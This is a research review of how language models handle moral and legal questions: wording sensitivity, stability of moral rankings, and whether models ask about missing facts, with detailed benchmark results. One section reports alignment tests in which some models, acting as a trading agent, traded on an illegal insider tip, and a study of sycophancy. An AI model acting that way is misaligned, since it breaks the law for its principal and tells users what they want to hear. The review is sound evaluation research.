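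Sauter and Schirmer reused the method with the same templates in late 2025. On ambiguous dilemmas, most of the 2023 models had been close to 50%, but 19 of the 22 newer ones leaned against breaking the rule in a typical scenario. Part of the difference could come from the scenarios, because they used an edited subset. The averaged score is invariant to question form and option order, as they say, because it averages over both, but the model itself may still be very sensitive to them.

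### Two averages from the trolley problem

Himmelreich's trolley experiment used four wordings and collected 100 answers for each, which gives a yes rate for each wording. Scherrer and colleagues' method would average these rates. The entropies in this table are calculated with every answer other than yes grouped into one category.

| | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes rates (%) | 14, 14, 100, 99 | 86, 94, 94, 97 |
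| Mean (%) | 56.75 | 92.75 |
| Range (points) | 86 | 11 |
| Average entropy within a wording | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.99 | 0.38 |

The mean is a fair summary for o3, but no wording gave GPT-4o a yes rate close to its mean of 57%. GPT-4o answered each wording about as consistently as o3 did, so the mean makes it look more undecided than it was. About two thirds of the entropy in its pooled answers comes from differences between wordings. The mean also depends on which wordings the researcher included. Adding two more variants with yes rates like the original prompt's would lower GPT-4o's mean to 42.5% without any change in the model.

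Collecting more answers to the original prompt would not have revealed that GPT-4o says yes to another wording 100% of the time. It would only have made the 14% estimate for the original wording more precise. The standard error of a rate p estimated from n answers is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), which for a rate of 14% is about 3.5 percentage points with 100 answers and about 0.35 with 10,000.

If the wordings are a fair sample of the ways people ask, the variance of the overall mean is roughly

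B ÷ K + W ÷ (K × M)

where B is the variance between wordings, W the variance within a wording, K the number of wordings and M the number of answers to each. Raising M reduces only the second term. A budget of 400 answers is therefore usually better spent on 40 wordings with ten answers each than on four wordings with a hundred each, provided that somebody can write 40 variants that really ask the same question. Even four is difficult. One of Himmelreich's asks whether pulling the lever is permissible, and the others ask whether one should do it.

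### Wording in alignment tests

Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and many use one fixed scenario. Two informal experiments, both published as online posts, reworded such tests.

One study used a well-known simulation in which the model works as a trading agent and receives an illegal tip that could save its company. The experimenters wrote 36 variants that changed names, formatting, sentence structure or the whole text, and ran each 300 times on seven models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 never traded on the tip. DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 235B did, and for three of these four the rate ranged from zero under one variant to at least 70% under another. Changes to the wording had the largest effect, but names also mattered. Llama traded on the tip in 43% of runs when its employer was called Meridian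 Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management.

Random sampling can't explain a gap of 45 points over 300 runs, and repeated runs of the unchanged scenario varied far less. The figures for the full rewrites are harder to interpret than those for the company names, because some rewrites altered small details, such as the size of a loss or the kind of deal in the tip, and because the range of 36 results will be wider than the range of four. The three models that always refused may have done so only because this scenario was an easy case for them.

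The original scenario also produced more violations than the variants on average. The experimenters suggest that models may have seen the published text in training, or that it contains cues the rewrites removed. A test that used only the original would have overstated how often these models break the law.

The other experiment, a five-day project in 2026, tested 14 models on honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It varied the prompts in 26 ways, from typos to changes of tone. It found no clear evidence that stronger models were less affected or that deeper changes had larger effects. The only consistent result was that presenting a question as hypothetical increased sycophancy, mostly in weaker models. With only two or three base prompts per test and four runs per variation, the project could easily have missed real patterns. It also repeated the unchanged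 prompts 20 times, and for nearly all models the variations changed the sycophancy scores more than repetition did. The difference was less clear for honesty and persuasion.

### Evidence that judgments are stable

Models can also be quite consistent. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how wrong 90 short acts were. They ran the test five times within five hours, reordering the acts each time. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, ranged from 0.84 for Gemini to 0.94 for GPT-4, Grok and Claude. A second measure, the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.51 to 0.77.

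For a person who asks only once, the intraclass correlation is the more relevant figure because it measures the reliability of a single run, while alpha measures the reliability of the average of all five. If the intraclass correlation is r, alpha is 5r ÷ (1 + 4r), so GPT-4's correlation of 0.77 corresponds to an alpha of 0.94. A correlation of 0.77 means that nearly a quarter of the variation in GPT-4's single-run ratings was noise. For Gemini, the share was about half, and its correlation fell to 0.05 on acts of disloyalty.

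These results still show that the ratings are not random. A model that gave every act the same rating would have a noise floor of zero, but it would score badly here because the intraclass correlation also requires ratings to differ between acts. The ratings could still change under a different prompt. Oliver and colleagues say that their findings depend on the one frame they used, which included an instruction that answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning. That instruction may have made the models more consistent than usual. Greater consistency also doesn't necessarily make judgments better. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues more than halved how often a model's verdicts flipped when the order of the options changed, but its moral judgment did not improve.

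*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies a harder test by checking whether a model's judgments are transitive. If a model judges that throwing a cat across a room is worse than cheating in a marathon, and that cheating is worse than defying a parent's curfew, it should also judge that throwing the cat is worse than defying the curfew. Without transitivity, no ranking of the acts can explain the choices. The experiment used six sets of seven acts, each act violating a different moral principle, and paired the acts within each set in all 21 possible ways. Five models, with reasoning off, judged every set in two presentation orders, which makes 60 sets of choices. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

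In 36 of the 60 sets, the violations could be ranked so that, in every pair, the model picked the higher-ranked one as worse with a probability of at least 0.5. Random choices would fit some ranking in only about one set in 400, so this is evidence that the choices follow a consistent order. Only eight sets met a stricter standard of at least 0.9 in every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

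Much of the structure depended on which act came first. In 26 of the 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. This is a strict measure, since one close pair changing sides is enough to alter a ranking of seven. But some changes were large, and in one of Grok's sets, physical harm dropped from the worst violation to the second least bad. Passing the test in a single order is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the pairs always listed the principles in the same sequence, a model that always chose the first act would produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and that ranking would reverse when the order did.

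Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choice probabilities over all 12 of its sets. After averaging, four of the five models each fitted a single ranking, and the four rankings were almost identical, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. The invented example below, which gives the probabilities of judging the first act worse, shows how averaging can create a ranking that none of the individual sets had.

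| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Set 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.90 | B beats A, C beats B, A beats C |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | A, then B, then C |

Wasson and colleagues call the shared ranking an artefact of averaging, but Huang's results suggest otherwise. He also averaged over opposite versions of a question, and his averages agreed well with numerical ratings and with decisions that models stated in their own words. Averaging over the two orders is easier to defend than averaging over the six sets, because it cancels a pull towards one position, whereas the sets contain different acts that a careful judge might well rank differently. A direct test would check whether the averaged ranking predicts a model's choices between new acts better than any single set's ranking does, but Wasson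 and colleagues did not try this.

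## Facts missing from a moral question

A terminally ill woman wants her life support switched off. Her grandson Nguyen holds her power of attorney, the legal authority to act for her, and must decide whether to do as she asks. The case, shortened here, comes from *Discerning What Matters*, in which Kilov and colleagues tested models' moral competence. The story leaves out what the doctors advised when Nguyen consulted them and whether the woman understands what she is asking for.

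A careful adviser notices that the story leaves out the woman's state of mind, judges that this matters, asks Nguyen about it, and revises the verdict when he answers. If she is clear-headed, her request carries great weight. If medication has left her confused, her request carries much less weight, and what she wanted earlier may matter more. The story does include her blue hair, but that detail doesn't affect the verdict.

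If the prompt includes "Answer yes or no," a model can still notice that a fact is missing and judge that it matters, but it can't respond with a question. It also can't revise its verdict, because it receives no new facts. A reader can't tell from a "yes" whether the model assumed the woman was clear-headed or never considered the matter.

In two prompts from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, the answer format limits what a model can say about missing facts. One prompt allowed only "It's good", "It's wrong" or "It's acceptable". The other, for Reddit disputes, included the label INFO for posts that omit details on which the judgment depends. With INFO, a model can report that something is missing but not what, and it gets no reply. A free-form answer can be conditional, which saves the user a round of questions. For example, a model could answer that Nguyen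 should follow her wishes if she is clear-headed, and otherwise find out what she wanted earlier.

### Recognising a gap without asking about it

Most of the evidence on whether models ask for clarification comes from factual questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared how often models recognise that a question is ambiguous with how often they ask what it means. They used 1,000 questions from an existing dataset, 575 of which its annotators had labelled ambiguous. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on whether the user means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. The study tested ten old models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

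Su and Cardie found that most models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of ambiguous questions when asked directly whether they were ambiguous. Yet when asked to answer the same questions, the models typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions.

The paper's title overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity. At least four of the ten also labeled more than half of the unambiguous questions ambiguous, so their success on the ambiguous ones came partly from a general tendency to apply that label. A model that acted on those judgments would ask users many needless clarifying questions. The prompt also asked for an answer, which may have discouraged the models from asking clarifying questions. Still, the gap between 60% and 5% is too large for these problems to explain fully.

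Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate but their clarifying questions even rarer. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. With the passages, the models were no better at identifying ambiguous questions and more likely to label a question unambiguous. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the presence of a passage as a sign that the question has an answer. For example, a passage about the 1982 film contains an answer to "Who played Annie?" but doesn't establish that the user meant that film.

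Telling models to ask for missing information helps, but only partly. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) gave reasoning models maths problems with necessary information removed. The models asked for it in about 25% of cases, and in about 50% when the prompt told them to ask if anything was missing. When they did ask, they mostly asked about the right thing, so their main failure was not asking.

### What training rewards

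*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of abstention, evaluates 20 models, mostly from 2024, on 20 datasets. These include more than 35,000 questions to which a model should not give a definite answer. In one example, a user gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight. The main score is recall, the share of such questions on which the model abstained. An LLM judge decided whether a model had abstained, and its decisions matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

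Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, to isolate the effect of training for reasoning. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. On maths problems with the context removed, they often invented the missing details. One of them, s1.1, became more accurate when it was allowed to reason at greater length, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Its reasoning often contained doubts that its final answer left out. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, so the effect may not hold for every reasoning model. All of these models are also well behind current ones.

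Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward causes this. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or a request for information earns 0. A model that has a probability p of guessing correctly earns p on average by guessing and nothing by asking, so guessing is never the worse choice. If a wrong answer cost c points, guessing would earn

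p − c(1 − p)

on average, which is positive only when p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, the model would do better to guess only when it was more likely to be right than wrong.

Su and Cardie propose a similar cause in training based on human ratings. If raters prefer direct answers over requests for clarification, training will make the model ask less often, even when it can recognise the ambiguity.

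Evidence from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, supports only part of this account. Abstention fell in the last stage, which rewarded checkable answers, as Kirichenko and colleagues would expect. But it had tended to improve in the two earlier stages, including one that trained the model on preferences between answers, so preference training doesn't always make a model less willing to abstain. The exception was questions whose context lacked a necessary fact, which are the closest to Nguyen's case. On these, abstention dropped sharply in the first stage, when the model was learning to imitate example answers and received no reward, so rewards are probably not the whole explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included too few such questions.

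A system prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, but not much more often on answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt repairs the underlying reasoning, but a developer who wants a model to give more careful advice could still use one.

These results apply only loosely to ethics. One of the 20 datasets consists of the moral dilemmas that Scherrer and colleagues wrote for their survey of moral beliefs. Many of these are hard because values conflict, so a model may abstain because the question is contested rather than because a fact is missing.

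### Five moral abilities

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on models' ethical competence and found only three that tested whether a model knows it needs more information. They think this is because the usual test allows only one message and one reply, so the model can't gather facts.

*Discerning What Matters* divides moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and recognising what further information would be relevant. Kilov and colleagues asked six models from 2024 and early 2025, as well as ordinary people, one question about each ability. About 590 other people then chose the better answer in each pair they were shown.

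The researchers used these choices to estimate a score β for each model and ability. The probability that a model's answer beats an ordinary person's is σ(β), where σ is the logistic function. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which corresponds to a probability of 58%.

The first experiment used 12 published cases. One was the well-known story of Heinz, who can't afford a drug for his dying wife that the druggist sells at ten times its cost. Almost every sentence in a story like this is relevant. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five abilities, and GPT-4o did better on four.

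For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 unpublished cases in neutral language and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. In one, a girl puts a pack of gum in her pocket, and her mother pays for the other groceries. The story never uses the word "steal", and it includes the irrelevant detail that it was the second Friday of the month. This table gives each model's chance of beating an ordinary person's answer, calculated from the published scores. "Even" means the difference was not significant.

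| Model | Relevant features, standard cases | Relevant features, buried facts | Missing information, standard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | Even | 54% |
| o1 | 56% | Even | Even |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% | 55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% | Even |
| Llama 3.3 | Even | Even | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Even | 45% | 54% |

When the facts were buried, three of the six models were worse than ordinary people at identifying relevant features, and two of those three were also worse at weighting them. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. This supports Kilov and colleagues' objection that prepackaged scenarios may make models look better than they are.

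The size of the reversal is uncertain. The two experiments used different cases, and most of the people comparing answers lived in North America in the first and in the United Kingdom in the second. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers for each case, so the human answers were better than average. Professional philosophers, added in the second experiment, did no better than other people on any ability. Perhaps the philosophers had no advantage on everyday cases, or the people comparing answers couldn't recognise one.

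Four models recognised missing information better than people did in the standard cases, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash did so when the facts were buried. Oddly, the same model was worse than people at identifying the features that matter, possibly because a long list of things to find out looks thorough even if most of them would not affect the verdict.

The prompt asked directly what other information might be relevant, so the study tested whether models could identify missing information when asked, not whether they would raise it unprompted. Su and Cardie's results show how much the two can differ. The prompt also asked for a recommended action before it asked about missing information, and the models never received that information. A model could therefore score well even if it recommended that Nguyen switch off the machines and only then added that his grandmother's state of mind would be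 relevant.

### An option to say "I need more information"

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The prompt gave each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and the models were allowed to answer that they were undecided. The researchers compared the models' choices with those of people in earlier studies.

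When the models had to choose a patient, their choices varied far less than people's. Across 14 pairs of patients, 17% of human choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of choices over 60 runs, depending on the model. Some of this difference is expected, since 60 answers from one model are not the same as answers from 60 people. Dickerson and colleagues argue that a hospital using one model would get this kind of repeated answer.

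Dickerson and colleagues then added the option to flip a coin. People used it across most of the pairs, while models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less than people. The researchers also replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". Models rarely chose these either, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

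Someone who flips a coin thinks the two claims are about equal, or doesn't want to choose between them, and another fact might not help, whereas someone who asks for information thinks a further fact could decide the matter. In the kidney case, that fact could be how long each patient has waited or how many years each would gain.

The models may also have rarely chosen "I need more information" because the task looks like an exercise with fixed rules, where the three listed attributes are the only facts. Choosing that option would not have given them any more information. People in such experiments also tend to accept the description as complete. The result therefore shows that listing the option is not enough to make the models use it, but it doesn't show that they failed to detect what was missing.

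Dickerson and colleagues also trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had flipped the coin. None of the models had chosen the coin before training. Afterwards they chose it often, but they seem not to have learned when people choose it. More than 60% of their coin flips were on decisions where the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip the coin in more than 75% of the decisions where the person had. A perfect match was impossible, because the models saw only the patients' details and not whose decision they were predicting.

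### Choosing which question to ask

Asking about every missing fact would exhaust users, so a model also needs a way to choose which questions to ask. ClarifyDelphi, published by Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues in 2023, was an early method for finding the question whose answer would change the moral verdict. It uses reinforcement learning to reward good questions, which ordinary training on checkable answers does not do. Snoswell and colleagues call it the clearest example among the three papers they found.

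An invented example based on Nguyen's case shows why this criterion is sensible. Suppose the probability that a model recommends switching off the machines is 0.9 if his grandmother is clear-headed and 0.3 if she is confused. Asking about her state of mind could then change the probability by 0.6. If the probability is 0.8 when the relatives agree with her and 0.7 when they don't, asking about the relatives could change it by only 0.1, and asking about her hair colour would not change it.

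Whether to ask also depends on how likely each answer is. If the doctors had already confirmed that she was clear-headed, asking again would almost never change the verdict, despite the difference of 0.6. The method also depends on the model's moral judgment. If the model wrongly ignored her state of mind, its verdict would be the same either way, and the method would not call for the question.

### Looking up norms and past cases

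A model can also look for missing material instead of asking the user. *IREA* (Han, Yeom and Kim, 2026) tested this with rules of thumb, short statements of how people ought to behave. The right rule can be hard to find because a story about a friend's repeated insults may share no words with a rule about disrespect. The method has a model rewrite both the story and the rule as a situation and a behaviour, then compares how similar the rewritten versions are in meaning.

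They used two datasets. Scruples consists of everyday moral conflicts, and NormAd tests whether a model can apply the norms of different cultures. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, gave the verdict that the dataset counts as correct.

| What the model received | Scruples | NormAd |
|---|---|---|
| The story only | 57.8% | 78.8% |
| The top rule from a plain search | 63.8% | 90.3% |
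| The top rule from their method | 67.9% | 92.9% |
| The rule that matches the story | 79.0% | 95.3% |

Rules clearly helped, and better search helped more. The better search ranked the matching rule first for only 35% of Scruples stories, compared with 21% for plain search, so rules that only resemble the matching one seem to be useful too.

The Scruples result in the bottom row is less impressive than it looks. That dataset came without rules, so Han and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write one for each story. Such a rule is close to a second opinion on the story, and a model that follows it may not be weighing anything. A real collection of norms would seldom contain a rule that fits a story so closely. The researchers also left out NormAd's neutral cases, because a model could get those right only if it received an irrelevant rule. Those cases might have shown that a model can decline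 to apply a norm.

Retrieval can settle the parts of a moral question that depend on written information, such as a hospital's policy, what people in a certain country consider rude, or how an ethics committee decided a similar case. For Nguyen, it might find guidance that a clear-headed patient may refuse treatment, though the law depends on where he lives. It can't determine whether his grandmother is clear-headed, how much her wishes should count against a relative's religious objection, or whether a widely accepted norm is a good one. A past case helps only if it resembles hers in the ways that matter, and deciding which ways matter is itself a moral judgment.

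Retrieval might even make a model less likely to ask Nguyen about her state of mind. Su and Cardie's models asked fewer questions once they had a relevant passage, and guidance on refusing treatment could have the same effect. The model might then apply the guidance as if the story had already shown that she understood her request.

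## Facts missing from a legal question

A tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating asks a chatbot how many days there are to file a claim. No single number is right for every tenant, because the applicable law and the court or tribunal that hears the claim depend on where the home is. The filing period may start on the day the tenant reported the fault, and the lease may also affect the answer. The tenant knows these facts or can look them up, but didn't include them in the question.

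Important facts are easier to leave out of a legal question than an ethical one. Most people would see that it matters whether Nguyen's grandmother is clear-headed, but whether a legal fact matters depends on rules the user has probably never read. For example, someone who loses a federal civil case in the United States normally has 30 days to appeal, but 60 if a federal agency is a party. A person who doesn't know this rule has no reason to mention who the other side was.

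### Three answers about an unheated flat

In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) use the tenant's question to compare three answers. The first says that tenants generally have 30 days. The second declines to give legal advice about housing. The third explains that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the forum. It also offers to describe the usual steps for requesting a repair, and asks where the tenant lives and when the tenant gave notice.

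They judge each answer by its legal warrant. A legal claim has warrant if it rests on an authority, such as a statute or a judgment, that exists, supports the claim, applies to the user's situation, is current, and has the legal force the answer gives it. These are their labels for the three answers.

| | "30 days" | Refusal | Asks for place and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources exist | Pass | Pass | Pass |
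| Sources are on topic | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sources support the statement | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The claim has warrant | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The response suits the situation | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The 30-day answer passes the first two checks because it cites no invented source and stays on the subject. The refusal passes four of the five because it claims almost nothing, so a benchmark that counted only false statements would give it a perfect score. It fails on response policy, Taranukhin and Shwartz's term for the choice between answering, narrowing the claim, asking for a fact, warning, abstaining and correcting a false premise. The tenant could have learned how to request a repair without saying where they live. The refusal also gives no hint of what is missing, so the tenant can't ask a better question next time.

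Under the scoring rules, an answer that states an unsupported deadline as settled law gets no credit for response policy, while a blanket refusal gets limited credit if a narrower answer was available. Giving the refusal more credit seems right for deadlines, because a tenant who gets one at least knows to look elsewhere. A tenant who believes in a false 30-day limit may miss a shorter one, or give up on day 31 when there was still time.

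Caution isn't always better, as the appeal deadline example shows. If the user lost to a private company, "yes, 30 days" passes every check and a refusal fails. The same answer fails if the user lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs, even if it cites the real rule, because that rule supports only the narrower statement that 30 days is the ordinary period.

A conditional answer would serve Nguyen well but is impractical for the tenant, who could live in any of many jurisdictions with different deadlines. It makes more sense to ask where the tenant lives.

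Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote all 18 answers to their six test questions themselves and tested no model. Their labels separate good answers from bad ones in examples designed to differ, but don't show how often real systems make the mistakes in the bad ones. Applying the labels on a larger scale would take a lot of expert time, which they estimate at 125 to 250 hours for a benchmark of 250 questions.

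### What people without lawyers leave out

A lawyer who asks a model a question has usually already picked out the relevant facts. Lou and Shin (2026) point out in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that the questions in the leading legal benchmarks also leave out irrelevant facts, present the rest in a legally sensible order, and make the stage of the proceedings clear. High scores therefore show how well a model reasons after someone has done part of a lawyer's job. Lou and Shin call this an upper bound, and argue that claims about access to justice need the lower bound, which is how well the model serves people who represent themselves.

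At least one party has no lawyer in about three quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed each year in US state courts. In a survey that Lou and Shin cite, federal judges and court clerks said that recurring problems in filings by people without lawyers include missing information and facts buried in the narrative. In an experiment with a mock online court, lay participants reported legally relevant details less effectively than lawyers working from the same facts, although a few did better than some of the lawyers.

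In their own experiment, Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams, added typing errors or sentences about beautiful scenery, and gave them to three small OpenAI models, including GPT-4o mini. Accuracy generally fell, which supports their view that messy input matters. But the models are old, and one typing error in every two to four words is more than most people make. The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of omissions, because they removed no facts from the questions.

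They also write that models silently supply assumed values for omitted facts 41.1% of the time, citing *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang and colleagues' 2025 study of underspecified prompts in general. That figure may instead be the share of unstated requirements that models guessed correctly, so it is safer not to use it as an estimate of how often models invent facts.

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate for legal questions. In a pilot study, 16 Chinese undergraduates, half of them law students, each read 50 civil cases for two minutes per case. They then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff. Each case had two decisive facts. The students without legal training omitted at least one of them in 176 of their 400 letters (44%), and the law students in 83 of theirs (21%), although the letters were of similar length. Real plaintiffs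 may omit facts less often, because they remember their own disputes better than a case they have read for two minutes, but they may also have reasons to leave something out.

The researchers gave the incomplete letters to three models from earlier in 2026 and had an LLM judge sort the replies. The table gives percentages.

| Reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the information is insufficient | 7.3 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
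| Gives advice for the different possibilities | 31.7 | 34.7 | 27.4 |
| Gives general advice that ignores the gap | 19.7 | 25.1 | 32.0 |
| Predicts the outcome | 41.3 | 34.4 | 36.3 |

In one letter, a farmer had taken a neighbour's sheep because her flock ate his crops. The police mediated, and both sides signed a document. Days later, the neighbour took 500 bundles of his cornstalks, and he wanted 4,500 yuan for them. Kimi-K2.5 told him he could "absolutely sue". The letter didn't mention whether the document gave her the cornstalks.

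Zhang and colleagues stress the first row of the table and conclude that models rarely tell users that facts are missing. That is a little harsh, because the conditional answers in the second row also deal with the missing facts. If both rows are counted, the models handled the missing facts acceptably in 32% to 41% of cases. They predicted an outcome about as often.

### Noticing the gap, asking, and predicting the verdict

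For the main benchmark, the LexPilot researchers turned 432 Chinese civil judgments into pairs of short consultation dialogues between a client and a lawyer. One version contains all the facts, and the other omits the facts that decided the dispute. The judgments cover 36 types of dispute, from divorce to bank cards. Two legal experts checked every dialogue against the judgment. The ten tested models include several released in the summer of 2026.

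In the first task, the model reads a consultation and must either predict the verdict or ask about one missing point. In the second, the model is told in the prompt that something is missing and has two attempts to ask about it. It succeeds if at least one question is relevant to the dispute and can be answered from the case facts. The table shows percentages for five of the models.

| Model | Asks when facts are missing | Predicts when facts are complete | Asks a useful question |
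|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84 | 61 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81 | 61 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80 | 62 | 69 |
| GLM-5.3 | 78 | 53 | 69 |
| LegalOne-8B | 77 | 59 | 62 |

These models ask for more information far more readily than those in the pilot study, presumably because the prompt offers asking as one of two allowed responses. They also often ask when they don't need to. Claude Opus 5 was the best at telling complete consultations from incomplete ones, yet it requested more information in 39% of the complete ones. Some of those requests may have been reasonable, since a careful lawyer would often want to know more than the facts a court later wrote down.

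LegalOne-8B, a small model trained for Chinese law, was better overall than all five general open models in the study at judging whether a story was complete, but worse than most of them at asking a useful question. Noticing that facts are missing seems easier than working out which ones. The three commercial models had the most trouble with disputes about amounts, such as how much of a loan remained unpaid, where the missing information may consist of several small figures.

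In the third task, the models predict whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each of the plaintiff's 657 claims. The score is a weighted Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" counts four times as heavily as confusing either with "partly supported".

| Model | No questions | Up to three questions of its own | Questions that recover the missing facts | Complete consultation |
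|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Average of all ten models | 0.35 | 0.39 | not tested | 0.51 |

Letting the models ask questions raised their average score by 0.04, about a quarter of the 0.16 gain from giving them the complete facts. Two of the ten models did slightly worse when they could ask.

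The missing facts mattered more than the choice of model. Claude Opus 5, the best model, scored 0.43 without them, and eight of the other nine models beat that score when they had the complete consultation. Lou and Shin predicted that better models will widen the gap between people with lawyers and people without. Consistent with this, the three commercial models had the highest scores on complete consultations and lost the most when facts were missing. However, Claude and GPT also had the two highest scores on incomplete consultations, so people without lawyers also gain from better models, though less.

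For the fourth column, the researchers showed each model the missing facts and had it write questions to draw them out. The model then predicted the verdict in a fresh session from the resulting dialogue alone. Even though the client had supplied every missing fact, scores were still 0.09 to 0.10 below those for the complete consultations, a gap about two thirds as large as the one between the third column and the last. Most of the shortfall that the paper's summary attributes to weak interaction may therefore have other causes, such as how the two versions present the facts.

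The researchers also had the models write questions that avoided the missing facts. Predictions after these dialogues were 0.045 to 0.055 worse than predictions made without any questions. Perhaps the extra exchanges distracted the models or made the case look more thoroughly examined than it was.

The simulated client in these tests is unusually helpful and answers every relevant question accurately and at once. When the client instead gave an incomplete or mistaken answer first and corrected it on the next turn, Claude's score fell from 0.52 to 0.45, which is barely better than not asking. People often misremember dates and amounts, so the benefit of asking is probably smaller in practice than the main results suggest.

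### Clients who hold back or have a theory

LexPilot treats whatever the client says as true. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) based *DLawBench* on the observation that clients are often wrong about their own cases. They chose 461 cases from published Chinese and US court opinions, and 25 legal experts wrote two versions of the facts in each, one as the client believes them and one as the court found them. The two versions conflict at least partly on 3,800 of the 5,532 facts.

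A language model plays the client and knows only the client's version. The tested model interviews this client for up to ten turns and then writes a legal memo. A panel of LLM judges compares the interview and the memo with both versions.

In one case, a worker injured at a factory left hospital and signed a 4,000 yuan settlement on the same day. He believed the agreement was invalid because the factory had pressured him. The court rejected that argument but cancelled the agreement as grossly unfair. The worker had signed before anyone assessed his disability, and without knowing that the factory had applied the day before to have the injury officially recognised. A good interviewer would ask for those dates. Olmo 3 32B Think, an open model, adopted the worker's argument that the agreement was invalid, missed the sequence of dates and misstated the settlement as 40,000 yuan.

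The benchmark covers 26 models, the newest of them from the spring of 2026. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Facts that reach the memo | Expert-listed questions asked | Facts treated correctly | Legal issues addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
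| LegalOne-8B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The memos mention most of the facts, but often treat a disputed belief as established or miss its legal significance. The benchmark's main score is the average of the last two columns. GPT-5.5 scores highest, at 0.56. LegalOne-8B was fairly good at noticing gaps in LexPilot but scores lowest here, at 0.08, so legal training evidently doesn't make a small model good at interviewing.

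The scores for questions asked are probably too harsh. In one inheritance case, the experts listed 15 lines of inquiry, most of them covering several documents or dates, but the interview allowed at most ten turns. Their list for a US case about police inaction includes obtaining phone records by subpoena and questioning officers under oath, which a lawyer might do later but can't do by talking to the client. The study also gives no scores for human lawyers, so it doesn't show how far a model scoring 0.56 falls short of one.

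Each client appears in four styles. The cooperative client shares information freely, the dependent one defers to the lawyer, the withdrawn one gives short or evasive answers, and the adversarial one challenges the lawyer. Models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones, while adversarial clients made much less difference. Any interviewer will learn less from someone who says little, and human lawyers might show the same pattern, though the researchers call it a paradox that models do worse when clients most need guidance. The finding shows that tests with only cooperative clients make models look better than they are.

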